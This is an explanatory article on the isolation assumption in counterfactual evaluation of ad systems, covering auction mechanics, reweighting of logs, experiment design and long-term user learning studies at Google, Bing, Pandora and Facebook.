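# How deployed learning systems change their users, and how long decisions can be treated as independent

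## What does it mean to treat each decision as a separate trial?

Search engines, social media feeds and chat assistants learn from the people who use them. When someone opens a page or types a question, the software picks something to show, and a record of what the person does next goes into training later versions. The software also changes its users. People who keep seeing useless advertisements learn to ignore them, and people who get good answers come back sooner. Both habits change the records the software learns from.

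When engineers compare two versions of a system, they mostly set this second influence aside and treat every decision as a separate trial, like a coin toss that has no effect on the next one. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, called this simplification the isolation assumption. Léon Bottou and most of his eight co-authors worked at Microsoft, whose search engine, Bing, places advertisements beside its results. Ad placement is a convenient example of the assumption because engineers wrote down nearly every step of the decision themselves.

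### One page, step by step

Suppose a person types "car insurance" into a search engine. Before the page appears, the ad placement software runs an auction. Advertisers have already submitted their bids. Each bid includes an ad, a set of keywords, a rule for how closely a query must match them, and the most the advertiser will pay for a click. The software uses the query and its context (the user's profile, the date, the time of day) to find the eligible ads and their bids.

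A statistical model then estimates the probability that the user will click on each eligible ad in each position on the page. The bid multiplied by this probability is the ad's rank-score. An ad with a $2 bid and a 5% chance of a click has a rank-score of 10 cents, which is what the search engine could expect to earn by showing the ad if advertisers paid their bids in full.

The software picks the arrangement of ads with the highest total rank-score, subject to limits. Some are policies, such as a ban on showing two ads from the same advertiser on one page. The most important limit is the reserve price, the minimum rank-score an ad needs to appear in a given position. At the time, Bing showed ads above the search results, in the mainline, and less conspicuously in a sidebar. Users notice mainline ads more, so they click more if the ads are relevant and are more annoyed if they are not. Raising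 the mainline reserve keeps weaker ads out of the mainline.

Finally, an advertiser pays only if its ad is clicked, and pays the smallest bid that would have left the outcome of the auction unchanged. For example, suppose three invented advertisers compete for one open place with a reserve of 5 cents. Ann bids $2 with a 5% chance of a click, so she scores 10 cents. Ben bids $1 with an 8% chance and scores 8 cents. Cal bids the most, $4, but has only a 1% chance of a click, so his score of 4 cents is below the reserve. Ann's ad wins, and a click costs her $1.60, because at that bid her score would equal Ben's. Without Ben, the reserve would set her price at $1.

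The scheme is still in use. Google's *About Ad Rank*, a guide for advertisers, describes a score that the company recalculates at every search by combining the bid with the ad's quality, including its expected click rate. In the guide's example, seven advertisers have scores between 80 and −35. A threshold of 0 keeps three of them off the page, and a threshold of 40 lets only two appear above the results. Chat assistants now carry ads as well. OpenAI's help page for advertisers says ChatGPT selects ads through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports tens of thousands of advertisers and more than a billion weekly users of the assistant.

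### The page as a set of equations

Bottou and colleagues represent the page view as a structural equation model, a set of equations that each give one quantity as a function of its direct causes.

| Equation | What it produces |
|---|---|
| x = f₁(u, ε₁) | the query and its context, from the user's intent u |
| a = f₂(x, v, ε₂) | the eligible ads, from the query and the ad inventory v |
| b = f₃(x, v, ε₃) | the bids that go with those ads |
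| q = f₄(x, a, ε₄) | the scores: click probabilities and reserves |
| s = f₅(a, q, b, ε₅) | the ad slate: the chosen ads and their positions |
| c = f₆(a, q, b, ε₆) | the price of a click on each ad |
| y = f₇(s, u, ε₇) | the user's clicks |
| z = f₈(y, c, ε₈) | the revenue |

Each ε is a noise variable, an independent source of chance. For example, two people who want the same thing may type different words, and ε₁ accounts for the difference. The variables left out of an equation matter as much as those included. In the seventh equation, clicks depend on the slate and the user's intent, but not on the scores q or the prices c, because users never see them.

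The engineers know six of the eight functions because they designed them. The other two, the first and the seventh, describe the user. According to the paper, the engineers lack sufficient documentation of how the user works, so they have to estimate these two functions from data.

Writing the system as a table of equations lets an engineer represent a change to it by changing one equation. To test a new click model, the engineer replaces f₄ and keeps the other seven functions. The new click model changes the scores, which change the slates and prices, then the clicks, and then the revenue. This reasoning is sound only if replacing f₄ changes neither the other functions nor the exogenous variables, which the equations take as given from outside. The exogenous variables are the user's intent u, the inventory v, and the noise variables, and they appear only on the right-hand side.

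### The isolation assumption

Exogenous variables still have causes. Users and advertisers worry about their budgets as the end of the month approaches, so user intents and ad inventories change with the calendar. More importantly, what people want from a search engine today, and whether they use it at all, depends partly on what it served them before. Modeling this dependence would require a copy of the eight equations for every page the search engine ever served, plus equations to link the copies.

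The larger model would be more faithful, but there is only one history from which to estimate it. Estimating an unknown function requires many observations of the same kind of event, and the whole history of a search engine is a single trial. There is no second history, in which the software placed other ads, to compare it with. An analyst who wants to learn anything from the logs therefore has to find a pattern that repeats within the history and treat its repetitions as independent trials. The page view is an obvious candidate. A single five-week experiment at Bing supplied 22 million of them.

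This is where the isolation assumption comes in: the outcome of one trial does not affect the other trials. In the mathematics, every page gets a fresh and independent draw of its exogenous variables from a joint probability distribution that is unknown but always the same. For a single page Bottou and colleagues assume that this distribution factorises:

P(u, v, ε₁, …, ε₈) = P(u, v) P(ε₁) … P(ε₈)

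The noise variables are thus independent of one another and of u and v. Intent and inventory stay together in one factor because they may have causes in common. In December more people look for presents and more shops advertise them. The separation between pages comes from the fresh draws, and for n pages, with the subscripts now numbering the pages, it amounts to

P(u₁, v₁, …, uₙ, vₙ) = P(u₁, v₁) × … × P(uₙ, vₙ)

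As long as the eight functions stay fixed, everything on a page follows from u, v and the noise, so an earlier page could only affect a later one through one of those. Drawing all three afresh from a fixed distribution rules this out. Yesterday's bad ads cannot make users less willing to click today, and last week's expensive clicks cannot lower this week's bids. A new f₄ does not alter P(u, v) either, so an engineer who tries out a new click model on paper changes the pages but not the users or advertisers.

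The assumption is a little stronger than the absence of feedback. It also fails when budgets run low at the end of the month, which the search engine doesn't cause. A change in users' behaviour over time therefore doesn't by itself show that the system caused it.

The name comes from thermodynamics, where an isolated system exchanges neither mass nor energy with its surroundings. A physicist may prepare several such systems differently and get different results, but what happens in one cannot affect another. No real system is perfectly isolated, but physicists still use the concept because a well-insulated vessel comes close enough for the length of an experiment. Bottou and colleagues treat each page view as isolated in the same approximate sense, and whether the approximation is close enough again depends on the length of the experiment.

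### From bandits to Markov decision processes

Machine learning has several models of a system that acts and collects rewards, and they differ in whether they make the isolation assumption. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several levers with unknown payouts and has to divide the pulls between trying out levers (exploration) and using the best one found so far (exploitation). In a contextual bandit, the player also sees a situation, the context, before each pull. A Markov decision process drops the isolation assumption, because each pull also changes the situation in which the next one takes place.

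The equations below follow those of Bottou and colleagues, but use capital letters to distinguish their variables from those in the ad model. A is the action, R the reward, X the context and S the state. The function π is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose an action.

| Model | Action | Reward | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit | A = π(ε) | R = r(A, ε′) | always the same |
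| Contextual bandit | A = π(X, ε) | R = r(X, A, ε′) | a new X from outside |
| Markov decision process | Aₜ = π(Sₜ₋₁, εₜ) | Rₜ = r(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ, εₜ′) | Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ, εₜ″) |

The function g in the last row is where the past gets in. The action at time t helps to determine the state Sₜ, and Sₜ is what the policy faces at time t + 1. In the contextual bandit X is exogenous and no such equation exists. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same border as a condition on probabilities,

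P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ) = P(wₜ)

where w is the state of the world and a the action. Knowing the previous state and the action does not help to predict the next state. The survey's first example of a problem to which contextual bandits apply is online advertising.

The ad placement model fits this framework if prices are discrete. The context is the intent and inventory (u, v), the action is the slate and click prices (s, c), and the reward is the revenue z. This version omits some details, such as the fact that users do not see the prices, so Bottou and colleagues prefer the full equations.

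Some versions of the contextual bandit rely on a weaker assumption than isolation. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) allows an adversary to choose the contexts, so they need not come from a fixed distribution. The adversary must be "oblivious", meaning that its choices don't depend on what the algorithm does. The end of the month then causes no problem, as long as the context includes the date. A user who has stopped clicking because of last week's ads is still a problem, because the algorithm has affected that user's intent.

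A bandit algorithm can still learn when each decision is treated as a separate trial. It constantly updates its policy based on past rewards, so earlier actions affect later ones through the algorithm's estimates, but they don't change which situations arise.

The choice of model can change which ad a system shows. Suppose a misleading ad earns 12 cents on average and an honest one earns 10, but the misleading ad also reduces the value of the same user's next visit by 3 cents. A contextual bandit algorithm counts only the reward on the current page, so it chooses the misleading ad. An algorithm that uses a Markov decision process can also count the next visit, which lowers the misleading ad's value to 9 cents and makes the honest ad the better choice. The bandit algorithm's data would include the later fall in revenue, but it would treat the fall as the arrival of less valuable users because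 its model doesn't link the ad to the next visit.

The Markov decision process assumes that the functions π, r and g stay the same over time, so each step provides another observation of the same rules, even within one long history. This avoids the problem of the single data point even though the rounds are no longer independent. Bottou and colleagues point out that it helps most when the history is long compared with the number of possible states. That condition is hard to meet if the state has to describe how weeks of pages have affected users and advertisers.

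### The three loops

Causes precede their effects, so the graph of a causal model cannot contain a cycle. A feedback loop, in which a system's decisions affect the conditions of its later decisions, must therefore be unrolled in time. Bottou and colleagues do this by linking copies of the page-level graph, one for each page that the same user sees. The arrows within each copy represent the eight equations. Two more arrows lead out of page t, one from the ad slate sₜ and one from the clicks yₜ, to show that both indirectly affect uₜ₊₁, the intent behind the user's next query. The isolation assumption removes these two arrows.

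In the user loop, a search engine that shows too many irrelevant ads can train its users to ignore ads, and can drive them to a competitor.

The advertiser loop works similarly through the inventory v. Advertisers track what their clicks cost and what business the clicks bring, and adjust future bids accordingly.

In the training loop, the system's decisions determine which ads users get a chance to click on, and hence what data the next click model learns from. In the equations, retraining replaces f₄ with a new function, and the loop does not pass through u or v. An analyst who treats f₄ as fixed, or as something that only an engineer changes, therefore leaves out the effect of the system's decisions on f₄.

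Auction theory explains how advertisers respond to the rules of an auction, and the theory of bandits and reinforcement learning deals with the choice between exploration and exploitation that the training loop creates. Both rest on simplified assumptions, and Bottou and colleagues judge that neither fully describes a working system. Meanwhile, the companies that run ad auctions added terms for ad relevance and user satisfaction to the rank-score, so that an ad likely to annoy people would need a higher bid to appear. These terms roughly account for the user loop in a formula that otherwise concerns a single page.

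Bottou and colleagues call the isolation assumption "only true up to a point" for search engines, and want analysts to state it openly and keep it under scrutiny. That means measuring signs of user and advertiser satisfaction alongside revenue, because a search engine can easily raise its revenue for a time in ways that leave both groups less satisfied. A large search engine serves thousands of pages a second, and each page raises or lowers the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers too slightly to reveal the problem on its own. Bottou and colleagues say these small effects take a few weeks to add up to something measurable, but they offer no measurement to support that figure.

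## What can be measured under this assumption?

The direct way to test whether a new click model for a search engine will do better than the current one is a controlled experiment. Engineers split the users at random into two groups, run the old model for one group and the new model for the other, and compare the results. Bottou and colleagues object that someone has to build the new model in full before such a test, and that each test typically takes a couple of months. A search engine also has limited traffic to divide among tests. The isolation assumption allows a less demanding method, which reuses records the system has already collected.

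### A question about a world that never existed

The cheaper method estimates how the system would have performed if the engineers had used the new model while collecting the data, "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". This is a counterfactual question because it is about a condition that did not hold.

The analyst replaces the scoring function f₄ in the equations of the page, keeps everything else fixed, and works out the average number of clicks that the altered equations would produce. Real users and advertisers would have reacted to the change sooner or later, so the situation these equations describe could not exist. Bottou and colleagues argue that this matters no more than the fact that the engineers didn't switch models. The average is still well defined, and the practical problem is to estimate it from the logs.

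An analyst can sometimes test a change by replaying old data. To test a new image classifier, for example, the analyst runs it on old labelled images and counts the errors. Replaying requires knowing every function between the change and the outcome. For clicks, one of these functions is f₇, the user's response to the page, which nobody knows. The logs contain users' responses only to the ads that appeared, not to the ads that would have appeared after the change.

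### Reweighting the logs

Reweighting gets around the missing function. Each of the eight equations corresponds to a conditional probability. The probability of everything that happens on one page, written ω, is the product of these eight and P(u, v), the distribution of intent and inventory. It is convenient to write the probability of the scores separately and to call the product of the other eight factors K(ω):

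P(ω) = P(q | x, a) K(ω)

The new model changes one factor: P\*(q | x, a) takes the place of P(q | x, a), where the asterisk marks the altered world. The average number of clicks per page in that world is

Y\* = Σ y P\*(ω)

with the sum running over all possible pages. The logs, however, come from P and not from P\*, so the next step is to multiply and divide by P(ω):

Y\* = Σ y · [P\*(ω) / P(ω)] · P(ω)

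This is an average over the kind of pages that the search engine really served, with the clicks on each page multiplied by the ratio in brackets. The eight factors in K(ω) appear in both halves of the ratio and cancel. For n logged pages, that leaves

Y\* ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = P\*(qᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ) / P(qᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ)

The user's unknown response, P(y | s, u), cancels, so the method doesn't need f₇. P(u, v) also cancels, but only under the isolation assumption. If the new model changed what people want or which ads advertisers offer, the numerator would contain a different, unknown P\*(u, v), and nobody could compute the weight.

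In a hypothetical example, a search engine randomly chooses a low or high reserve price for every page, picking the low one 80% of the time. An engineer wants to know how many clicks the search engine would have received if it had picked each price half the time.

| Reserve | Pages | Clicks | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 50 |
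| High | 200 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 30 |

The weighted clicks add up to 80 on 1,000 pages, or 0.08 per page, against 0.092 in the raw logs. The weighted figure is correct here, because pages with the low reserve average 0.10 clicks and pages with the high reserve average 0.06, and 0.08 is halfway between them.

### Randomisation and clipped weights

If the search engine had always used the low reserve, its old probability of using the high one would be zero. Computing the weight would then mean dividing by zero, and there would be no high-reserve pages to reweight. The system therefore has to try the alternatives at random at least some of the time.

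Variation without randomisation can mislead, as Bottou and colleagues show with three hours of Bing traffic. They compared 2,000 pages where the click model gave the top ad a low estimate with 2,000 where it gave a high one. Users clicked on the second ad on 6.2% of the first set and 7.5% of the second, as if a strong top ad helped the ad below it. But the relation reversed when the researchers also split the pages by the second ad's own estimate. Weak second ads got clicks on 5.1% of pages below a weak top ad and 4.8% below a strong one. For strong second ads, the figures were 18.1% and 15.6%. The user's intent probably explains this, because people who are shopping click more on ads in every position. A random draw is independent of the user's intent, so it avoids this problem.

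Randomisation doesn't help much if it hardly ever tries an alternative. If the search engine in the example had used the high reserve on only 1% of pages, ten pages out of 1,000 would each have a weight of 50. One more or one fewer click on those pages would move the estimate by 0.05, when the true value is 0.08. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 640 for the pages in the table and only about 40 in this case.

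Bottou and colleagues deal with this by clipping, which means setting to zero any weight above a limit. They usually used the fifth-largest weight in the data as the limit. Clipping makes the estimate vary much less from sample to sample but biases it. In the second case, a limit of 10 removes all ten high-reserve pages, which represent half of the new policy's pages, and the estimate drops to about 0.05. The analyst can still bound the error. The remaining weights average 0.5, so half of the probability is missing. If no page can receive more than one click, the missing half adds between 0 and 0.5, and the true value is between 0.05 and 0.55, before any allowance for sampling error. More data of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range. To narrow it, the search engine would have to use the high reserve more often.

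Language model training now commonly limits such ratios, which in this case compare a text's probability under the new and old versions of the model. *EPIC* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in this setting, where the limit introduces a controlled bias but lowers variance.

### The Bing reserve-price experiment

Bottou and colleagues applied the method to Bing's mainline reserves, the scores that ads need to appear above the search results. They asked how the system would have performed if they had multiplied all these reserves by a factor ρ, again without user or advertiser reactions. To supply the randomness, they modified the ad engine so that on every page it drew a number ε from a standard normal distribution and multiplied the mainline reserves by

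m = ρ exp(σε − σ²/2)

with ρ = 1 and σ = 0.3. The multiplier m follows a log-normal distribution, so it is always positive, and the term −σ²/2 keeps its mean at exactly ρ. About 95% of the multipliers lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment ran for five weeks and produced records of 22 million result pages. To match the isolation assumption, the researchers assigned individual page views to it at random, without regard to who the user was.

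Each page's weight is the ratio of two log-normal densities at the multiplier drawn for that page. For example, to estimate the effect of lowering reserves by 18%, the analyst sets ρ\* = 0.82. A page with a multiplier of 0.7 then has a weight of about 1.6, and a page with a multiplier of 1.3 has a weight of about 0.4. The analyst can reuse the same 22 million pages to estimate the effect of any other ρ\*, or of a rule that sets different reserves for different queries.

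The researchers estimated mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page over a range of reserves. Revenue was the least certain of the three because a few very competitive queries command high prices. The uncertainty also grew sharply for reserves outside the range covered by the multipliers. As a check, the researchers ran a second bucket of equal size during the same weeks, with reserves about 18% lower, and its measurements agreed closely with the estimates. Compared with a bucket without randomisation, the random multipliers slightly raised the number of mainline ads per page, while the differences in clicks and revenue were not significant.

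The researchers then improved the estimates without collecting more data. Users never see the scores, so a different reserve can affect clicks only if it changes which ads appear. For each page, they worked out the range of multipliers that would have led to the same ads, then weighted the page by the probability of that range under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If a slate of ads had a 22% chance of appearing under the old distribution and would have a 34% chance under the new one, its weight is 34/22, or about 1.5. This extended the range of reserves for which they could make accurate estimates.

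Many current systems cannot supply the probabilities that reweighting needs. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain that at Meta the ranking model is only one stage of ad delivery, and that later steps such as caching and audience targeting leave no record of how likely each ad was to appear. They train a model to predict clicks and apply it to the ads that a new ranking model would have picked. The predictions are least reliable for ads that the old system rarely showed, so the researchers propose an ordinary experiment when the new ranking model would show many of these. Their analysis also assumes that each user responds to a given ad the same way whichever ranking model is running, which again leaves out user learning.

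### Why the agreement does not test the assumption

The match between the two Bing buckets is good evidence that reweighting works on a real system, but hardly any evidence for the isolation assumption, because both buckets drew their pages from the same people. A regular user's pages were spread across the full range of multipliers, the second bucket, and the ordinary traffic outside the experiment.

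Suppose that 2% of all pages went to the bucket with lower reserves. Someone who saw 100 pages during the five weeks would have seen about two with lower reserves, and the average reserve for that person would have fallen by 0.36%. Such a small change is unlikely to teach anyone to ignore ads. If it did, the person would also ignore ads on pages in the other buckets, so a comparison between buckets would largely miss the effect. The online textbook *A/B Testing* calls this leakage. Because the design prevented sustained exposure to any one setting, the experiment could not have revealed a reaction to such exposure.

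*People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) calculates how much a test can understate an effect when the same person receives a mixture of treatment and control. It studies advertising tests that assign treatment by cookie, the small file a website uses to recognise a browser. One person may have several cookies. If each of a person's n cookies has the same chance of treatment, the owner of a treated cookie has, on average, just one more treated cookie than the owner of an untreated one. The test therefore measures the effect of one extra treated cookie, but the advertiser wants to know the effect of treating all n. If every cookie adds the same amount, the test understates the full effect by a factor of n. In simulations based on Facebook data, the factor was about three. By the same arithmetic, if an effect built up evenly over 100 page views, a test that assigned treatment separately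 for each page view would measure a hundredth of it.

Mixed exposure can also exaggerate an effect. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (Offer-Westort and Dimmery, 2021) describes a test of ten video player settings that Facebook ran once with a single setting for all of a user's videos and once with a setting drawn separately for each video. Compared with assigning settings by user, drawing them by video gave standard errors about a third as large, but measured effects about one and a half times as large. The videos in a session share one internet connection, so a video that loads a lot of data in advance does better when the others load less. That advantage disappears when they all have the same setting.

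### Assigning whole users

The alternative is to show each user the same version throughout. This reduces precision, because some people click far more than others, and these differences no longer cancel between the groups. Deng, Longbotham and colleagues (2011), in *Choice of the Randomization Unit in Online Controlled Experiment*, simulated both designs for a measure of clicks per page and found about one-seventh the variance when they assigned versions by page view rather than by user. They also point out that a page-level test cannot measure visits per user, since every user belongs to both groups, and that it is unsuitable for effects that need a consistent experience over time. Those measurements would show whether people are coming back less often or learning to ignore ads.

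The two designs also measure different effects. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) gives the example of hiding the comment box under stories in Facebook's feed. Hiding it on a random 5% of every user's stories measures how the change affects responses to a single story. If it is hidden on all stories for 5% of users, those users may change how they treat stories in general and how many they read.

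Even when each user gets only one version, advertisers bid for clicks from both groups, so their bids respond to a blend of the old and new reserves. Splitting the advertisers is harder because several of them compete in each auction, and Bottou and colleagues judge that controlling for users and advertisers at once is "probably impossible". Sooner or later, a page shown to a user assigned to the new version will include an ad from an advertiser assigned to the old one, and one of them will have to get the wrong version.

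Later designs use such mixed pairs. Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Randomization Designs*, select buyers and sellers at random and apply a change only where both are selected. If the change is to show extra product reviews, selected buyers may move their spending from unselected sellers to selected ones. The analyst can detect this by comparing how much selected and unselected buyers spend with unselected sellers. To measure such spillovers, the researchers assume that the outcome for a pair depends only on its own treatment, the share of sellers treated for that buyer and the share of buyers treated for that seller. This is a strong assumption for an ad auction, where it matters which rivals are bidding. The design also gives selected buyers and sellers a mixed experience, so it cannot show how they would react to a change applied everywhere. Researchers are also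 still studying the simpler, ordinary experiment, which splits only one side of the market. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) examines which side that should be.

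## How do a system's decisions change its users?

An experiment that keeps each person on the same version throughout gives people time to change, but does not by itself show that they did. A team in Google's search advertising group worked on this problem for years. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured user learning, a lasting change in people's behaviour caused by what the system has shown them. People can become less likely to look at ads or click on them, which is called ads blindness, or more likely to, which is called ads sightedness.

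### Why a longer test is not enough

Google could not measure how users learn to respond to ads by running an ordinary A/B test for several months and watching whether the gap between the two groups widened or narrowed. Hohnhold and colleagues explain why in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. A change to the ads usually has an immediate effect. If the search engine shows more ads, people click on more of them the same day, before they have had time to learn anything. The effect of learning comes on top of this and is often much smaller. The immediate effect also drifts as the seasons change and engineers update the rest of the system, and even a small drift can hide the learning.

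Suppose that version B shows more ads than version A and immediately raises clicks by 10%. Over three months, the people who see B become 2% less likely to click on any given ad. If nothing else changed, B's lead would shrink from 10% to 7.8%, and the test would reveal that users had changed. But if the test ends in December, when people are shopping and the extra ads alone would raise clicks by 13%, B's lead will be 10.7% (1.13 × 0.98 = 1.107), and an analyst would conclude that people had, if anything, become more likely to click on ads.

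Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to remove the drift with a statistical model. Many things could shift the immediate effect. Most don't interact with the change under test, but it is hard to predict which will. Because user learning is so small, the estimate would also depend too heavily on the model's assumptions to justify an expensive decision.

### Two comparisons that isolate learning

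The team's solution was to compare people who see the same thing today but saw different things in the past.

One way to measure how a system has changed its users is to add a post-period. After months of an A/B test, engineers switch everyone to version A but keep the two groups separate. In the example, the people who used to see B would now click 2% less than the others. Both groups now see the same version, so there is no immediate effect that could change over time, and the gap must come from what the groups saw before. The team also ran a pre-period, with version A for everyone before the test began, to check that the groups were alike at the start.

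A post-period gives no result until the treatment ends, which can take months. The second design gives a result every day. Google usually identifies users in experiments by cookie. One group of cookies gets version B every day. A second group also gets B, but engineers draw it afresh each day from a large pool of cookies that otherwise get A. They call the first a cookie experiment and the second a cookie-day experiment. Someone in the cookie-day group today almost certainly saw A yesterday and will see A again tomorrow, so B has had little chance to change that person's habits. In the December example, the cookie-day group's clicks are 13% above the control group's, and the cookie group's are 10.7% above. The cookie group's clicks are therefore 2% lower than the cookie-day group's, and the season doesn't distort this comparison because it affects both groups.

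| Comparison | Version today | Version in the past | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | B against A | B against A | immediate effect and learning together |
| Post-period | A for both | B against A | learning |
| Cookie against cookie-day | B for both | B against A | learning |
| Cookie-day against control | B against A | A for both | immediate effect |

The mixed exposure that was a weakness of the Bing reserve-price experiment is useful here, because it supplies people who are new to B.

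Both designs also test the isolation assumption. If earlier pages had no effect on how users respond to later ones, two groups that see the same version today would click equally often regardless of what they saw last month, but at Google their click rates differed.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they use cookies to track users. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, warns that cookies do not last and that the users who remain in a long test may not resemble those who started it. When someone deletes a cookie, their next one may be assigned to a different group, so part of the treated group has had little treatment. This would make learning look smaller than it is, but the loss of cookies could also leave the two groups with different kinds of people. Hohnhold and colleagues checked for such errors by running comparisons in which no learning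 should appear and by confirming that larger changes produced larger effects. They also point out that ad quality predicted the results, and they see no reason why it should predict errors caused by cookies.

The method has spread beyond search. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used fixed and re-randomised groups to study how LinkedIn members respond over time to different amounts of advertising in their feeds.

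### What Google's users learned

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to Google's ad load (the number of ads shown) and to its ranking algorithms. In each case, people's willingness to click on ads moved gradually towards a new level and settled there. An exponential curve described the movement reasonably well:

L(t) = L∞ (1 − e^(−kt))

Here t is the time since the change began, L(t) is the learning so far, L∞ is the final amount of learning, and k is the learning rate. The final amount differed between changes, but the same value of k fit all ten. The pace of learning therefore did not depend much on what people were learning.

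A curve of this shape shows how much a short test misses. If people completed half of their learning in 30 days (an invented figure), a two-week test would capture only 28% of the final effect, and a three-month test would capture 87.5%. The curve describes an average across the population, which could come from everybody becoming slightly less interested in ads or from a few people losing interest entirely.

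Hohnhold and colleagues found that blindness and sightedness depend mainly on the relevance of the ads people have seen or clicked on and the quality of the pages those ads led to. This helps explain why showing more ads on a page tends to cause blindness. An auction places the best-scoring ads first, so the extra ads are usually worse than the ones already there.

The evidence for this comes from few cases. Each data point took a whole study, usually with about three months of treatment, and several studies tested similar changes. Because a complicated model might fit so few results by chance, Hohnhold and colleagues preferred simple, interpretable ones. Their models predicted how users would react to a fairly wide range of changes in ad load and ranking, but reactions to changes in page design were much harder to explain.

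In 2011 Google used these results to change the formula that ranks ads in its auction. The new formula accounted for the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. The long-term studies let Google measure what the rough relevance terms in such formulas should achieve. The team also found that user learning was particularly strong on smartphones, and Google cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A short A/B test could easily have supported the opposite decision, since more ads bring in more clicks at first.

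### Twenty-one months of audio ads

Google's studies mostly concern whether people click, but a service can also lose people altogether. The internet radio company Pandora studied this in an unusually long experiment. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora normally interrupted the music four times an hour, with one or two ads each time. The experiment varied the number of interruptions (three, four or six an hour) and the average number of ads in each (1, 1.5 or 2). Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, who kept it for all 21 months. Another 10% formed a control group with the normal schedule.

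The group with the heaviest ad schedule heard 5.0 ads an hour, 84% more than the 2.7 heard by the group with the lightest. The heaviest schedule was meant to have four times as many ads as the lightest, but the difference was smaller because Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play and changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening.

In the final month of the experiment, the Pandora listeners who heard the fewest ads listened for 1.8% more hours than the control group, and those who heard the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer. Listening fell almost linearly across the groups, by about 2.1% for each additional ad per hour. Playing ads singly or in pairs made little difference, although there was weak evidence that listeners preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

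The effect took a long time to develop. Goli and colleagues expressed it as an elasticity, the percentage change in listening for each 1% increase in ads, which was about −0.02 after the first month and −0.07 by the end. The gap between the groups grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months, so an experiment of a month or two could have understated the effect by a factor of three. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with specialists from 15 online platforms, notes that Pandora's effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. It adds that learning in Google's mobile ad studies was also still increasing after many weeks.

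Pandora's experiment had no post-period or cookie-day group, so it does not separate learning from the immediate effect as Google's designs do. But only about 18% of the decline in listening came from shorter listening on the days when people used Pandora. Another 42% came from active listeners using it on fewer days, and 40% from people not using it at all in the final month. Goli and colleagues caution that the people who leave may differ from those who stay, so the split is approximate. An ad that plays during a session cannot have influenced the decision to open the app, so when people come back less often, the cause has to be something they heard earlier. The isolation assumption excludes such effects, and an analyst who treated each session as a separate trial would have missed most of the decline.

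Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners respond slowly because they need time to notice a change in the number of ads, which is less obvious than a change in price, and because listening to music is partly a habit, which takes time to weaken.

Some Pandora listeners responded to more ads by paying $4.99 a month for the ad-free version. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of people who subscribed by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so more than two people left for every extra subscriber. Older listeners were more likely to subscribe, and younger ones to leave.

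The researchers also tried to estimate these effects from records of ordinary listening, without the experiment, and the results were badly wrong. One standard method, which tracks how each person's listening changes as their ad load changes, estimated a 6.6% loss for each additional ad per hour. The experiment found a loss of 2.3% for comparable listeners. Part of the reason is that listening also affects ad load. Advertisers limit how often one person can hear the same ad, so someone who listens all day starts to run out of ads, and heavy listening goes with a low ad load even if nobody minds the ads. For subscriptions, the records wrongly suggested that more ads made people less willing to pay. Logs of a system's actions and its users' behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how the system changed those users, unless somebody varied its actions at random and kept the variation in place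 for long enough.

*Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads*, an older study, reached a similar conclusion about a single unpleasant experience. It used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, in which ordinary operations happened to show different ads to different visitors, about 10 million people in all. People who saw intrusive ads afterwards visited, searched and clicked up to 6% less than others, and the reduction continued over sixty days. In a separate survey, people confirmed that some of the ads were more intrusive than others. The researchers concluded that Yahoo was charging too little for intrusive ads, because the price did not make up for the later visits it lost. Natural experiments give less assurance than deliberate randomisation that the groups were alike.

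### Users who hardly seem to mind

Other experiments suggest that people tolerate ads well. In the longest, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a randomly chosen group of users since 2013. The company randomly adds some new users to this holdout group when they open an account, so most of its members have never known Facebook with the usual ads. In 2022, when the group contained 0.5% of all users, researchers invited people from inside and outside it to take a survey. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, report on 53,083 people and find no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook.

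The survey did not mention ads. It offered each person between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and the researchers carried out a random 2% of the choices. They used the answers to estimate the amount at which half of the users would accept. According to the 2024 working paper, this was $31.04 for people who saw ads and $31.95 for those who did not. The margin of error is consistent with ads lowering this amount by up to about $3, or a tenth.

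Among the same people, however, those with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people away to other websites, and that time is a poor measure of how much people benefit. This is plausible, but annoyance would also reduce time, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The survey also reached only people who had used Facebook within the past month, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away for good. At Pandora, such people accounted for two-fifths of the lost listening. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research.

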